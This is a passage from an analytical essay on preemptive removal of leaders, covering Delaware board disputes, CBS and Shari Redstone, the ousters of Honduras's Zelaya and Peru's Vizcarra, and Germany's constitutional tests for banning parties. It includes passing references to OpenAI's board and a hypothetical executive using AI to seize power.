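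Hill and Turner (2021), in *Bäcker v. Palisades Growth Capital II, LP*, quote the trial court's view that "there must be some affirmative deception before equity will intervene". The case against the Bäckers would have been weaker if they had only plotted in secret. The Delaware Supreme Court (2021) upheld the finding of deception and said that the trial judge had not created a duty to give notice of regular meetings.

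Directors in Delaware may therefore plan a removal in secret and carry it out at a regular meeting, but they take a legal risk if they lie about it. Laster found that Hood's ruse had no effect on whether Klaassen attended, and Hood could have asked for the two executives without giving a false reason. If directors cannot wait for a regular meeting, they must give whatever notice the bylaws require for a special one, even if it alerts the person they mean to remove.

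Directors should not count on acquiescence either. Altman and Demoulas contested their removals almost immediately, and a leader who does that preserves any claim of deception. The judges in these cases also did not ask whether staff and investors would accept a surprise dismissal. Allegro's directors delayed any announcement and let Klaassen draft his own account of the change, which briefly gave him a reason to cooperate.

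### CBS and its controlling shareholder

A board can dismiss a chief executive, but a controlling shareholder can usually dismiss the board. The independent directors of CBS, the television company, faced this problem in 2018. Shari Redstone controlled National Amusements, a family company that held about 79.6% of the votes at CBS but 10.3% of its economic value, because most CBS shares carried no vote. National Amusements had similar control of Viacom, which had been part of the same company as CBS until 2005.

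Chancellor Andre Bouchard described the dispute in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018). Redstone tried to merge CBS with Viacom in 2016 and again in January 2018. CBS formed a special committee of five independent directors to consider the idea. On Sunday, May 13, the committee decided that a merger would be bad for every shareholder except National Amusements. Its members feared that Redstone would respond by replacing directors and using the new ones to force the merger through.

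They proposed to take away her voting control first. CBS would give new voting shares to all its shareholders, including holders of non-voting shares, in proportion to what they already owned. National Amusements owned only about a tenth of the company, so its share of the votes would fall from about 80% to 17%, while nobody's share of the company's value would change. *In re CBS Corporation Litigation*, by Ross Aronstam & Moritz, one of CBS's law firms, later put the reduced figure at about 20%.

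The board planned to vote on this at a special meeting on Thursday, May 17, and Redstone could have replaced the directors before then. So on Monday the committee and CBS asked Bouchard for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a court can impose before hearing the full case. The order would have stopped Redstone from changing the board or the bylaws until the board's decisions took effect. CBS promised not to issue the new shares until the courts had ruled on whether the plan was lawful.

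Going to court gave Redstone two days' warning. About an hour before the hearing on Wednesday, National Amusements told Bouchard that it had used its votes to amend CBS's bylaws. Any dividend, including one paid in shares, would now need the approval of 90% of the directors at two meetings at least twenty business days apart. Three of the fourteen directors were its own nominees, so it could block the plan. Bouchard imposed the ban for a day while he considered his decision.

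### The evidence and the test

The committee had five main pieces of evidence. Redstone had put her family's personal lawyer on the board, and he had passed on her wish to replace certain directors. She had talked to possible new chief executives without the board's authority and belittled the chief operating officer. In the merger talks she had refused ordinary safeguards for a public company, including a vote by all the unaffiliated shareholders. She had told the head of another company not to make an offer for CBS. There were also reports that she was ready to replace directors who opposed the merger.

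Most of this came from Redstone's opponents, although each committee member had sworn to it and she filed no sworn statement in reply. The reports of what she planned to do next were the weakest evidence. Her conduct in 2016 was better evidence, because she had removed Viacom's chief executive and replaced several of its directors just before she first pursued the merger.

To win the order, the directors had to show three things:

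- they had a "colorable" claim, meaning one that was not frivolous;
- they faced imminent harm that no court could put right later;
- they would suffer more without the order than Redstone would suffer under it.

National Amusements argued that the test should be stricter because the order would permanently take away its chance to act before the board's vote. Bouchard disagreed, partly because the new shares would not take effect until the courts had ruled. The directors had helped to keep down the standard of proof they had to meet by making their plan reversible.

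Bouchard found their claim colorable, especially since CBS had told investors for years that its board was independent. The finding meant only that the accusation deserved a hearing, but CBS (2018) welcomed it in a statement that day. Bouchard also agreed that the danger was real, because National Amusements had just rewritten the bylaws.

He still refused the order, because he thought a court could fully repair the harm afterward, even if the lawsuits would be slow, expensive and messy. A judge could strike down the new bylaw, reinstate directors whom Redstone had improperly removed, and hear a challenge to an unfair merger.

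In the threshold formula, a later remedy reduces *M*, the harm from a missed threat. If litigation would later repair nine-tenths of that harm, *M* in the earlier example falls from 19 to 1.9, and the threshold rises from 5% to about 34%. Bouchard did not use numbers, but a judge who thinks the damage can be repaired later has good reason to hold back. That reason disappears when the harm is permanent. If a chief executive used AI to seize control of a government, there might be no court left that could enforce a judgment.

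### When a board may dilute a controller

On the third part of the test, Bouchard had to weigh two lines of cases. *Adlerstein* and an earlier Supreme Court ruling recognized a controlling shareholder's right to act first to protect that control. Other judges, relying mainly on the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), had suggested that a board might sometimes dilute a controller to prevent a wrong.

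That case concerned Katy Industries, in which the Carroll family held 50.6% of the votes. The family had offered the other shareholders $25.75 a share. An outside bidder then offered $27.80 for the whole company, on condition that Katy grant it an option to buy up to 20% of the stock. Using the option would have cut the family's share of the votes to about 40%, too little to block the sale. The board refused to grant the option, and shareholders who wanted the higher price asked the court to order the board to do so.

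Chancellor Allen declined. The Carrolls had no duty to sell, and the two prices were not comparable because the outsider was paying for control of the company, which the family already had. Allen saw no sign that the family was exploiting anyone.

But Allen also described a case in which dilution might be proper. The directors would have to act in good faith and reasonably believe that the controller was abusing its power and exploiting, or threatening to exploit, the minority shareholders. Elsewhere in the opinion, Allen referred to a threatened "serious breach of fiduciary duty", meaning the duty to treat those shareholders fairly. The directors would bear a heavy burden to justify the dilution, and they could not do it simply to keep their own seats. Since a threat can be enough, Allen accepted preemptive action in principle. But he did not need to rule on this possibility, and he gave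 no figure for how likely the breach must be.

CBS's directors had a much better claim to fit that description than Katy's shareholders did. Their difficulty was practical, because a controller who must be warned before a special meeting can replace the directors before they vote. Bouchard acknowledged this and asked how a board could ever use the power that Allen had described. A court could give directors a short "breathing space" to deliberate, but none had ever done so, and he thought it would take truly extraordinary circumstances. He treated *Adlerstein* as the clearest precedent and ruled for Redstone.

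Cleary Gottlieb's *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute* (2018), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the judge resolved the tension between the two lines of cases. But the judge himself wrote that the urgency of the request prevented him from considering the point further. He had about a day to decide, and he did not rule on whether CBS's plan was lawful.

The case for granting the order was stronger than the result suggests. The order would have restrained Redstone for a limited time and left her votes intact until a court had examined the plan. But it would also have let a board freeze its majority owner's rights based on a claim that was merely not frivolous, and other boards with less cause for alarm would have asked for the same.

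### What became of the fear

CBS's board declared the dividend that evening, still subject to court approval. A trial was due in October, but the two sides settled in September. Les Moonves, the chief executive, resigned the same day, after more women accused him of sexual assault and harassment. CBS cancelled the dividend. National Amusements agreed not to propose a merger with Viacom for two years, but Axios' *CBS readies for a new era without Les Moonves* (2018) reported that the independent directors of either company could still start one.

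Fortune (2018) reported that six directors who had voted for the dilution gave up their seats, and that the new board had eleven independent members and two from National Amusements. Axios reported that Redstone helped choose the new members. The main protection against a forced merger therefore depended on the independence of directors she had helped choose.

CBS and Viacom agreed to merge in August 2019, less than a year after the settlement, and completed the $30 billion deal that December. CBS shareholders sued, alleging that Redstone had made the company overpay for Viacom. Viacom shareholders also sued, alleging that she had sacrificed their interests to consolidate her control. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights let both suits proceed (on the CBS suit, see Stempel, 2021, *Judge Rules Former CBS Shareholders Can Sue Over ViacomCBS Merger*).

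Both suits settled without a verdict. Sena and Lubitz (2023) report in *Paramount Global Settles CBS* that Viacom's former shareholders settled for $122.5 million. The CBS suit settled for $167.5 million in April 2023, two months before trial. According to *CBS Corporation*, an account by Kessler Topaz, lawyers for the shareholders, the defendants and their insurers paid that sum to the merged company, on the theory that CBS itself had overpaid.

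The committee's fear was partly borne out. The merger it had opposed took place, with Redstone in control. But the six directors who left in September 2018 kept their seats for almost four months after Bouchard freed her to remove them, so they did not face the immediate purge they expected. Nobody has proved that she forced the merger. Slights decided only that the accusations were plausible enough to go forward, and defendants often settle to avoid the risk of a trial. The Viacom suit also gives reason for doubt, because a price that was too generous to Viacom should have pleased its shareholders, although a controller could in principle have harmed both groups.

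Bouchard had already accepted that the danger was real, so later events are a better test of his belief that a court could repair the harm. Shareholders got their case heard and won a large settlement, equal to a little over half a percent of the deal's value. But the money arrived more than three years after the merger, which stayed in place. The money went to the merged company, so former CBS shareholders shared the benefit with Viacom's, and those who had sold their stock got nothing. CBS's directors were partly responsible, because they gave up the dividend a month before a trial that could have decided whether they had been entitled to declare it.

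## Honduras and Peru: two presidents removed on two kinds of ground

OpenAI's directors said only that Altman was "not consistently candid", and few people accepted that as a reason. The removals of two Latin American presidents allow a rough test of whether a more exact ground works better. Under Article 239 of the Honduran constitution, an official who proposed letting presidents serve a second term lost office at once. In June 2009 soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country after his opponents came to fear he wanted to stay in power. Peru's constitution lets Congress remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity", which it doesn't define. Congress removed President Martín Vizcarra on that ground in November 2020.

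Peru's Congress removed Vizcarra over bribes he had allegedly taken years earlier, which no court had yet examined. His removal shows how a legislature can use a vague ground and unproven allegations about past conduct against a president. Of the two cases, only Honduras involved removing a president for a feared future act.

### The poll and the court orders

Hondurans were due to elect a president, a Congress and local governments on November 29, 2009, using three ballot boxes. Zelaya wanted a fourth, for a vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. In March he ordered a national consultation, planned for June, on whether to add the fourth box.

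Zelaya's opponents suspected that he wanted to be re-elected, although the 1982 constitution limited presidents to one four-year term in a lifetime. He had allied himself with Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, and some observers feared that he would follow the presidents of Venezuela, Bolivia and Ecuador, who had rewritten their constitutions in ways that weakened the checks on presidential power.

The evidence of this aim was circumstantial. The proposed question did not mention presidential terms. In *Open and Shut* (2009), a confidential cable that WikiLeaks later published, diplomats at the US Embassy in Tegucigalpa wrote that they knew of no occasion when Zelaya had publicly stated this aim. Voters would also have chosen his successor on the same day they voted on the assembly, so the plan as announced could not have kept him in office that November. Opponents replied that he would dissolve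 Congress the day after the June poll and call the assembly immediately, but the embassy classed that as supposition.

The evidence that Zelaya was defying the courts was much better. The Law Library of Congress's *Honduras* (2009), a report prepared for US legislators, sets out the sequence. On May 26 Zelaya withdrew the consultation and ordered an "opinion poll" on the same question. An administrative court suspended the consultation the next day, and on May 29 it extended its order to any other act with the same aim. Zelaya told the armed forces to help with the poll anyway. An appeals court rejected his appeal on June 16.

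General Romeo Vásquez, the head of the armed forces, then refused to guard the ballot boxes, and Zelaya dismissed him on June 24. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal a day later, but Zelaya publicly refused to comply. When the electoral authorities confiscated the poll materials, he went with a crowd of supporters to take them back. The poll was scheduled for Sunday, June 28.

Like OpenAI's directors, Zelaya's opponents could document that he was escaping oversight, but they were guessing what he would do once free of it.

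### From a warrant to an exile

By June 26 the chief prosecutor had accused Zelaya before the Supreme Court of treason, abuse of authority and other crimes and asked the court to arrest and suspend him. The court assigned the case to one of its justices, who issued an arrest warrant in secret.

*Honduras*, a report by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR), describes how heavily armed soldiers stormed the president's residence at about five on a Sunday morning. They put him, still in his pajamas, on a military aircraft to Costa Rica, although the warrant had authorized them to bring him before a judge. The constitution forbids expelling any Honduran, and even the Law Library of Congress, whose report is otherwise favorable to the removal, concluded that the soldiers had violated this ban.

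The army's lawyers argued that flying Zelaya out of the country prevented deaths. If soldiers had taken him to court, they said, crowds would have tried to free him and troops would have had to fire on them. This, too, was a prediction of harm that had not happened. The commission found that security forces still killed at least seven people while suppressing protests against the new government.

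Congress met the same day. Its secretary read out a resignation letter supposedly signed by Zelaya, and the members accepted it. They then passed a decree that removed him for his conduct and did not mention the letter. Zelaya denied writing the letter. The decree made Roberto Micheletti, the president of Congress, president of Honduras. He was next in line because the vice president had resigned to run for the presidency. Reports described the vote as unanimous, but at least one member had walked out, and a source in the leadership of Congress told the US embassy that too few members were present for a valid vote.

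Other governments quickly condemned the removal. The Organization of American States (OAS), the main regional body, called it a coup in its *Resolution on the Political Crisis in Honduras* (2009), adopted on July 1. Three days later it suspended Honduras by 33 votes to none. No foreign government recognized Micheletti's presidency, according to The Tico Times' *Truth commission Zelaya victim of Honduras coup* (2011). The suspension lasted almost two years, until an elected successor, Porfirio Lobo, agreed to let Zelaya come home without facing prison.

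### What Article 239 left out

*La herencia de JOH* (Mendoza, 2026) prints the full text of Article 239, which barred former presidents from holding the office again. Anyone who broke this rule or proposed changing it, and anyone who supported such a proposal "directly or indirectly", would immediately lose office and be barred from public posts for ten years. Another article made the ban on re-election impossible to amend.

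Zelaya's opponents argued that this provision took effect automatically. On their reading, he stopped being president when he proposed the assembly, so Congress only had to fill a vacancy.

Cassel's *Honduras* (2009), an analysis for the American Society of International Law, shows why automatic removal under Article 239 doesn't work. If Zelaya had violated the article, he might have ceased to be president months earlier, when he first promoted a new constitution, and every order he had signed since then would be in doubt. The article defined the forbidden act fairly exactly, but it provided no hearing and didn't settle whether Congress or the courts would decide that a violation had occurred, how strong the evidence had to be, or what would happen if the president denied the accusation.

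The prohibited act was also broad enough to cover many politicians besides Zelaya. The US embassy pointed out that Honduran officials, including presidents, had proposed allowing re-election since the first government elected under the 1982 constitution, and had kept their posts. Micheletti had considered legislation for a fourth ballot box when he led Congress, and Lobo had endorsed the idea. If merely supporting an assembly violated Article 239, then Micheletti, who replaced Zelaya, and Lobo, who won the next election, were disqualified too, and those enforcing the article could choose whom to remove.

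Honduras is a weaker test of a precise ground than it first appears, because Congress does not seem to have relied on Article 239 when it removed Zelaya. Cassel checked every provision cited in the decree, and Article 239 was not among them. The embassy did not find it in the court file either. Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, nevertheless writes that Congress removed Zelaya for violating that article. Zelaya's opponents invoked it afterward, when they needed a better justification than the one they had used.

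### The legal defense and the truth commission

The US Law Library of Congress defended the removal on grounds other than Article 239. Honduras had abolished its impeachment procedure in 2003, but the Honduran Congress could still "approve or disapprove" the conduct of the executive and interpret the constitution by a two-thirds vote. The report concluded that Congress had implicitly interpreted "disapprove" to include "remove". All fifteen Supreme Court justices, the chief prosecutor and the great majority of Congress defended the outcome. Civilians remained in charge throughout, which made the removal very different from Latin America's past military takeovers.

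This defense depends on a broad reading of one verb. Congress never announced that it was interpreting the constitution, and if the embassy's source was right about attendance, it could not have had the two-thirds majority it needed. The judges' agreement also supports the defense less than it seems to, because, as Opinio Juris' *The (Arguably) Legal Coup in Honduras* (2009) notes, the Supreme Court never decided whether Congress could remove a president. On June 29 the court sent Zelaya's criminal case down to an ordinary trial court because he was no longer a high official. The embassy thought prosecutors could have made a good case against him on several charges, but nobody had weighed the evidence in public or let him answer it.

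An OAS-backed truth commission published its findings in July 2011. Human Rights Foundation's *Honduras* (2011) quotes the commission's four-part test for a coup: the victim is the president or another civilian with full control of the executive, the perpetrators use violence or coercion, they act suddenly, and they clearly violate the constitutional procedure for removing the victim. The commissioners found all four elements. Revistazo, a Honduran news site, reported that they also found that the resignation letter was false and that Congress had no power either to dismiss Zelaya or to appoint Micheletti.

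The commissioners held Zelaya partly responsible for the crisis because he had ignored court orders, and they criticized the OAS for sending a mission to accompany a poll that Honduran authorities had declared illegal. The commission's legal advisers had reached a similar view of both sides, according to Harvard Law School's *Feldman, Landau and Sheppard recommend constitutional reforms for Honduras*. Zelaya rejected the criticism and challenged his accusers to name the law he had broken.

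The commissioners blamed part of the disaster on the constitution, which they thought had no clear procedure for dealing with a president who attacks it. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group whose legal report had supplied the four-part test, disagreed. The prosecutor could already prosecute a president before the Supreme Court, and the foundation argued that Zelaya's opponents could have removed him lawfully that way. Its argument is strong, because the prosecutor had begun that process two days before the soldiers arrived.

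A trial would have been too slow to stop the poll, but seizing the ballot boxes would alone have prevented it, without removing Zelaya. On June 26 the administrative court ordered the armed forces to seize them, and they did so on the morning of the arrest. Zelaya might have tried again, but he would have faced an open criminal case and an army that had already refused his orders.

### What followed from the word "coup"

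Zelaya's removal fits the strict political-science definition of a coup much better than any of the company cases, since state officials used soldiers and broke the law to unseat a sitting president. All four elements of the commission's test concern who was removed and how, so his removal counted as a coup even if his misconduct meant he deserved to lose office.

In the company disputes, "coup" was mostly an insult, but between governments the word can have legal consequences. President Obama said the coup was "not legal", but his administration avoided the term "military coup", which would have required it by law to suspend aid. It still suspended much of the aid as a matter of policy. Cassel explains that the OAS's founding charter allows a member to be suspended when force has overthrown its government. Whether that had happened in Honduras was debatable, because Congress had replaced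 the president peacefully. A newer democratic charter also covers an "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order", so OAS members had to judge whether Hondurans had followed their own constitution.

Defenders of Zelaya's removal therefore had to show that someone had the authority to remove him in that way, but they never did. Proving that he was dangerous would not have been enough.

Zelaya slipped back into Honduras in September 2009 and took refuge in the Brazilian embassy, but he never returned to the presidency. The people who removed him achieved their immediate aim, although the removal led to deaths and Honduras lost aid and foreign recognition.

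### Who ended the ban

Six years later, Zelaya's opponents succeeded in ending the ban on re-election. In December 2014, fifteen members of Congress, almost all from the governing National Party, asked the Supreme Court to strike down part of Article 239. Former president Rafael Callejas later made a similar request. On April 22, 2015, the court's constitutional chamber declared the article inapplicable because the ban violated human rights, including the right to stand for election. It also struck down a criminal provision that set a prison term of six to ten years for any former president who tried to return to office.

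Critics noted that politicians behind the change had also been involved in removing Zelaya, according to Fox News' *Almost 6 years after coup, Honduras high court voids ban*. LatinNews' *Honduran supreme court lifts constitutional ban on re-election* reported that Zelaya became one of the ruling's loudest opponents and called it "illegal and arbitrary".

Landau, a former legal adviser to the truth commission, traces the ruling to a purge in late 2012, when Congress replaced four of the chamber's five justices after they voted against a law the governing party wanted. Congress had no power to impeach them and gave itself that power only afterward. The ban had lasted more than thirty years as an unamendable part of the constitution, but it depended on judges whom Congress could replace.

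President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017 under the 2015 ruling. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that re-election is not a human right, which removed the ruling's main legal support. *La ilegitimidad de la reelección presidencial* (Mejía Rivera, 2026) argues that Article 239 therefore remains valid and that Hernández's second term was illegitimate. But the ruling was still in effect in July 2026, when Hernández was preparing to return to Honduras. President Trump had pardoned him after a US court sentenced him to 45 years for drug trafficking. In July 2026 an opposition legislator also introduced a bill to regulate re-election and limit presidential terms, according to La Prensa's *Diputada hondureña propone regular la reelección presidencial* (2026).

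Honduras has since restored impeachment, which Zelaya's opponents lacked in 2009. The Honduran research center CESPAD (2026) reported in April that within a few weeks Congress had used it against the public prosecutor's office, the Supreme Court and the electoral authorities. CESPAD was less concerned with whether each official had done something wrong than with how the proceedings were reshaping the state. A clear procedure establishes who may remove an official, but a majority can still abuse it if the grounds for removal are loosely defined.

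### Madison's objection

On September 8, 1787, delegates to the convention that wrote the US Constitution debated how broad the grounds for impeachment should be. Their draft allowed the impeachment of a president only for treason and bribery. George Mason of Virginia thought this too narrow, because a president could subvert the constitution without committing either, and he proposed adding "maladministration". James Madison objected that such a vague term would amount to "a tenure during pleasure of the Senate", which was to conduct the trial. Senators could treat any policy they disliked as maladministration and remove the president for it, which would make the president their subordinate.

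Gouverneur Morris added that an election every four years would deal with maladministration. Mason withdrew "maladministration" and proposed "other high crimes and misdemeanors" instead, which the convention accepted. That phrase is also imprecise, and Americans have disputed its meaning ever since. But it at least requires accusers to identify a grave wrong, which gives an accused president a specific charge to contest.

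### Peru's undefined phrase

To remove a president, Peru's Congress needs only to declare him permanently morally incapable, by a vote of two-thirds of its 130 members. The phrase dates from the nineteenth century, when "moral" could also mean "mental", and many Peruvian lawyers think it originally referred to a president who had lost the capacity to govern. Legislators have come to use it for almost any kind of dishonor. In 2000 they applied it to Alberto Fujimori, who had fled to Japan and tried to resign by fax.

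Vizcarra was popular with the public but had almost no support in Congress. In September 2020 legislators tried to remove him over recordings in which he seemed to coordinate his aides' answers about government contracts for a singer. Only 32 voted in favor. In the following weeks newspapers reported that witnesses cooperating with prosecutors had accused him of taking bribes from construction companies when he was governor of the Moquegua region. He denied it. On November 9 Congress voted on a second motion, which needed 87 votes and passed with 105 in favor, 19 against and 4 abstentions.

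Unlike Zelaya's opponents, Peru's legislators clearly had the power to remove a president. They followed the procedure and let Vizcarra speak in his own defense, and he left the palace that night without contesting the vote. But they had no finding that he had taken the bribes, and no agreed reason why an unproven allegation amounted to permanent incapacity.

Manuel Merino, the head of Congress, became president the next day. Large protests spread across the country, and many demonstrators called the removal a coup, although Congress had used a constitutional power. Many objected that legislators, a number of whom were under investigation themselves, had taken over the government during a pandemic and five months before an election. They were not defending Vizcarra's honesty. Two young men died in the police response on November 14, and Merino resigned the following day. Congress then chose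 Francisco Sagasti, who had voted against removing Vizcarra. Vizcarra did not return to office, even though the government that replaced him lasted less than a week.

The government had asked Peru's Constitutional Tribunal in September to rule on how Congress could use "moral incapacity" to remove a president. The tribunal ruled on November 19, ten days after Vizcarra's removal. It voted four to three to dismiss the case because the dispute was over, and it did not define moral incapacity. Congress could therefore still use the same ground against later presidents.

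In November 2025 a court convicted Vizcarra of taking bribes as governor and sentenced him to fourteen years in prison. The court's verdict matched the legislators' suspicion, but they had acted without the evidence that five more years of investigation and a trial produced. Waiting would also have been much less risky than it can be when the feared harm lies ahead, because the alleged bribes were already years old and prosecutors could pursue them once his term ended in July 2021. The best argument for acting sooner was that the constitution shielded a sitting president from most criminal charges, so only Congress could hold him to account before then.

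Peru's next elected president, Pedro Castillo, survived two motions for moral incapacity. On December 7, 2022, hours before Congress was to vote on a third, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. Congress removed him for moral incapacity that day with 101 votes. Unlawfully dissolving Congress is one of the few offenses for which prosecutors can charge a sitting president under the constitution, but legislators used the vaguer ground because it was faster and needed only one vote. The army, the police and the courts were able to side with Congress quickly because Castillo had acted in public. His supporters still rejected the outcome, and dozens of people died in the protests that followed.

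Castillo's removal suggests that a clearly visible act can largely make up for an imprecise ground, but it left the vague ground no less open to misuse. In October 2025 Congress removed his successor, Dina Boluarte, for moral incapacity amid anger over rising crime, without a single vote against. Her failure to control crime was close to what Mason had meant by maladministration. In February 2026 Congress removed her replacement, José Jerí, without invoking moral incapacity at all. He had become president because he led Congress, so legislators censured him in that role, which took only a simple majority.

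## Germany: a legal test for acting before the harm

Peru's Constitutional Tribunal could have defined "moral incapacity" in November 2020 but chose not to. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, is also broadly worded on when the state may act against people who threaten democracy. But the Federal Constitutional Court has explained in detail, in published rulings, what that wording requires, mostly in cases about banning political parties. Its test lets the state act before any harm has occurred.

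### Why the Basic Law allows early action

Adolf Hitler became chancellor lawfully in January 1933. In March, after the police had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, parliament passed an act that let his government make laws alone. By July the Nazi Party was the only legal party. In 1937 the political scientist Karl Loewenstein, who had emigrated to the United States, argued that democracies needed special laws against movements that use democratic freedoms to destroy democracy. He called this "militant democracy", and the Basic Law puts the idea into practice.

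Officials in the Weimar Republic, the democracy that Hitler destroyed, had the power to act early against the Nazis but used it erratically, and nobody had settled what should trigger its use. The authorities banned the Nazi Party after Hitler's failed putsch in 1923, then let it re-form in 1925. In April 1932 one government banned the party's paramilitary wing, and in June the next government lifted the ban.

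Under Article 21 of the Basic Law, as quoted in Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), parties are unconstitutional if, by their aims or their followers' behavior, they seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order" or to endanger the country's existence. The article also protects parties from the government, because only the Constitutional Court can declare a party unconstitutional. At least six of the eight judges on the panel must agree. Only the federal government or one of the two chambers of parliament, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, can ask the court for such a ruling.

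### Article 18 and the individual

Article 18 is closer to removing a leader because it applies to individuals. Anyone who abuses certain rights, such as free expression, assembly or association, to fight the democratic order can forfeit them. The Constitutional Court decides which rights are forfeited and for how long, and can also bar the person from voting, standing for election and holding public office. The Bundestag, the federal government or a state government can apply to the court for a forfeiture ruling.

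All four applications so far have failed. The federal government applied in 1952 against Otto Ernst Remer, a former general who helped lead a neo-Nazi party, and the court rejected the application in 1960. A 1969 application against Gerhard Frey, a far-right newspaper publisher, failed in 1974. Two 1992 applications, against the neo-Nazis Thomas Dienel and Heinz Reisz, failed in 1996.

Delay explains part of this record. In Frey's case the judges considered how dangerous he would be in future, and the government had not shown that he would be dangerous enough. A person who looks dangerous when the government applies may have lost his followers by the time the court rules. When the court ruled in Remer's case, his party had been illegal for almost eight years. Prosecution is also quicker when someone has already committed a crime. In early 2024 more than a million people signed a petition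 for an Article 18 case against Björn Höcke, a regional leader of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), but a petition cannot start a case.

### The Communist Party ruling of 1956

The court has banned two parties. In October 1952 it banned Remer's Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazis, and in August 1956 it banned the Communist Party of Germany. The Communists had won 2.2% of the vote in the 1953 federal election and held no seats in the Bundestag.

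The judges held that a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future, as long as it had an actively aggressive attitude toward the democratic order. They therefore required strong evidence of the Communists' aims but no evidence that the party could achieve them. A government could use such a rule against any small radical party, even a harmless one.

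### The 2017 test, step by step

In December 2013, the Bundesrat asked the Federal Constitutional Court to ban the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), an extreme-right party founded in 1964. The court unanimously refused in January 2017. Its summary of the judgment, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), sets out what an applicant has to prove.

The applicant must first show that the party's aims are hostile to the free democratic basic order, which the judges defined narrowly as human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A party can therefore oppose much of the constitution without meeting this condition for a ban. The judges also held a party responsible for its leaders and publications, but for ordinary members' behavior only if it reflects a basic tendency in the party or the party has adopted it.

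Article 21 "is not a means for prohibiting views or an ideology", so a party can be banned only if it also works actively and systematically toward its aims. It need not have created a specific danger yet.

Last, the applicant must show "specific and weighty indications" that the party could at least possibly achieve its aims, a condition the judges called potentiality. The judges expressly abandoned the 1956 ruling on this point. They reasoned that the constitution does not need a ban to protect it from a party whose acts do not even suggest that it might succeed.

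The NPD had hostile aims and pursued them systematically. It wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community", which would have stripped migrants, minorities and others of most of their rights. But it had fewer than 6,000 members and a single seat in the European Parliament. In more than fifty years it had never established itself permanently in a state parliament, and no other party there would form a coalition with it.

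The judges also considered whether the NPD could achieve its aims through intimidation. The party dominated one tiny village, Jamel, which they treated as a special case. They accepted that its followers sometimes frightened people, but left such cases to the police and the criminal courts.

"Possible" is a low standard, and the judges attached no percentage to it. But outsiders could check their evidence by counting members, seats and willing coalition partners. Employees at OpenAI had no comparable evidence to check when they read that Altman was "not consistently candid".

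The judges refused to weigh a ban's benefits against its harms in each case. Once an applicant proves all the requirements, the party is unconstitutional. This fixed test gives frightened accusers less room to exaggerate the danger than the threshold formula does, but the court can't ask for stronger evidence when a ban would be unusually disruptive.

### Informants in the leadership

An earlier attempt to ban the NPD had collapsed in 2003, chiefly because the domestic intelligence services had informants high up in the party (Theil 2017, *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*). If paid informants help to run a party, nobody can tell how much of its conduct the state has caused. Four of the seven participating judges wanted to continue, but the other three saw an obstacle that could not be removed, and their votes were enough to stop the case.

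The Bundesrat therefore had to prove in the second case that the intelligence services had deactivated every informant in the party's leadership by the time it announced its plan to apply for a ban. This requirement has a real drawback, because the state must stop watching from the inside just when it thinks the party is most dangerous, but it makes the evidence much more credible.

### A ladder of measures

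A ban is the most severe of several measures, and the milder ones require less proof. In its headnotes, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) calls a ban the sharpest weapon a democracy has against an organized enemy, "albeit a double-edged one".

| Measure | Evidence needed | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance as a suspected case | Concrete indications of efforts against the democratic order | Intelligence service; administrative courts if the party sues | The AfD nationally |
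| Classification as confirmed extremist | Certainty, and a hostile tendency in the party as a whole | Intelligence service; administrative courts if the party sues | Several AfD state branches |
| Loss of state funding and tax relief | Hostile aims and planned action | Constitutional Court | The NPD's successor, 2024 |
| Ban | Hostile aims, planned action and a possibility of success | Constitutional Court | Two parties, in 1952 and 1956 |

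The domestic intelligence services can start watching a party without a court's approval, though the party can sue afterward. They may use covert methods such as informants against a suspected case. In June 2026 a higher court in Bavaria left the state's surveillance of the AfD in place, as Ellerton (2026) reports in *Court Rules Bavarian Domestic Intelligence Agency May Monitor AfD*. Judges there had found concrete indications of anti-constitutional aims, including statements that defined the German people by ethnic descent.

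Being classified as a confirmed extremist group mainly affects a party's reputation, but other authorities may act on the classification. In August 2026, for instance, Brandenburg banned AfD advertising in schools because the state's intelligence service had classified the party's Brandenburg branch as confirmed extremist.

Parliament added the loss of funding because of the NPD case. The judges hinted in 2017 that lawmakers could create sanctions milder than a ban, according to a briefing from the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2024), a state parliament. Parliament amended Article 21 that July. The new paragraph covers parties "oriented towards" undermining or abolishing the democratic order, even if they have no chance of success.

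In January 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court applied it to the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), and excluded the party from state funding for six years [*The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding*, 2024]. The practical effect was small, because the party was already winning too few votes to receive subsidies and so lost only its tax relief [DW, *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party*, 2024].

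The state does not have to take these steps in order. The Bundestag could apply for a ban on a party that no intelligence service had ever classified.

### The AfD: classification and challenge

The AfD is a far larger party than the NPD ever was. It came second in the federal election of February 2025 with 20.8% of the vote. On May 2, 2025, the federal domestic intelligence service announced that it had reclassified the AfD from a suspected case of right-wing extremism to a confirmed one. Its main reason was the party's ethnic idea of the German people, which the service said led to constant agitation against migrants and Muslims. The service said it had largely confirmed its earlier suspicions.

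The AfD sued three days later. On February 26, 2026, the administrative court in Cologne barred the service from using or publicizing the new classification until the court decides the full case (Verwaltungsgericht Köln, *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen*, 2026). The judges were sufficiently certain that people within the AfD were working against the democratic order, but they did not think these efforts marked the party strongly enough to give it an anti-constitutional tendency overall. Knauth (2026), in *Verhandlung über AfD-Einstufung im März*, reports that the main hearing will begin on March 10, 2027 and that the losing side can appeal. Until the court rules, the AfD remains a suspected case.

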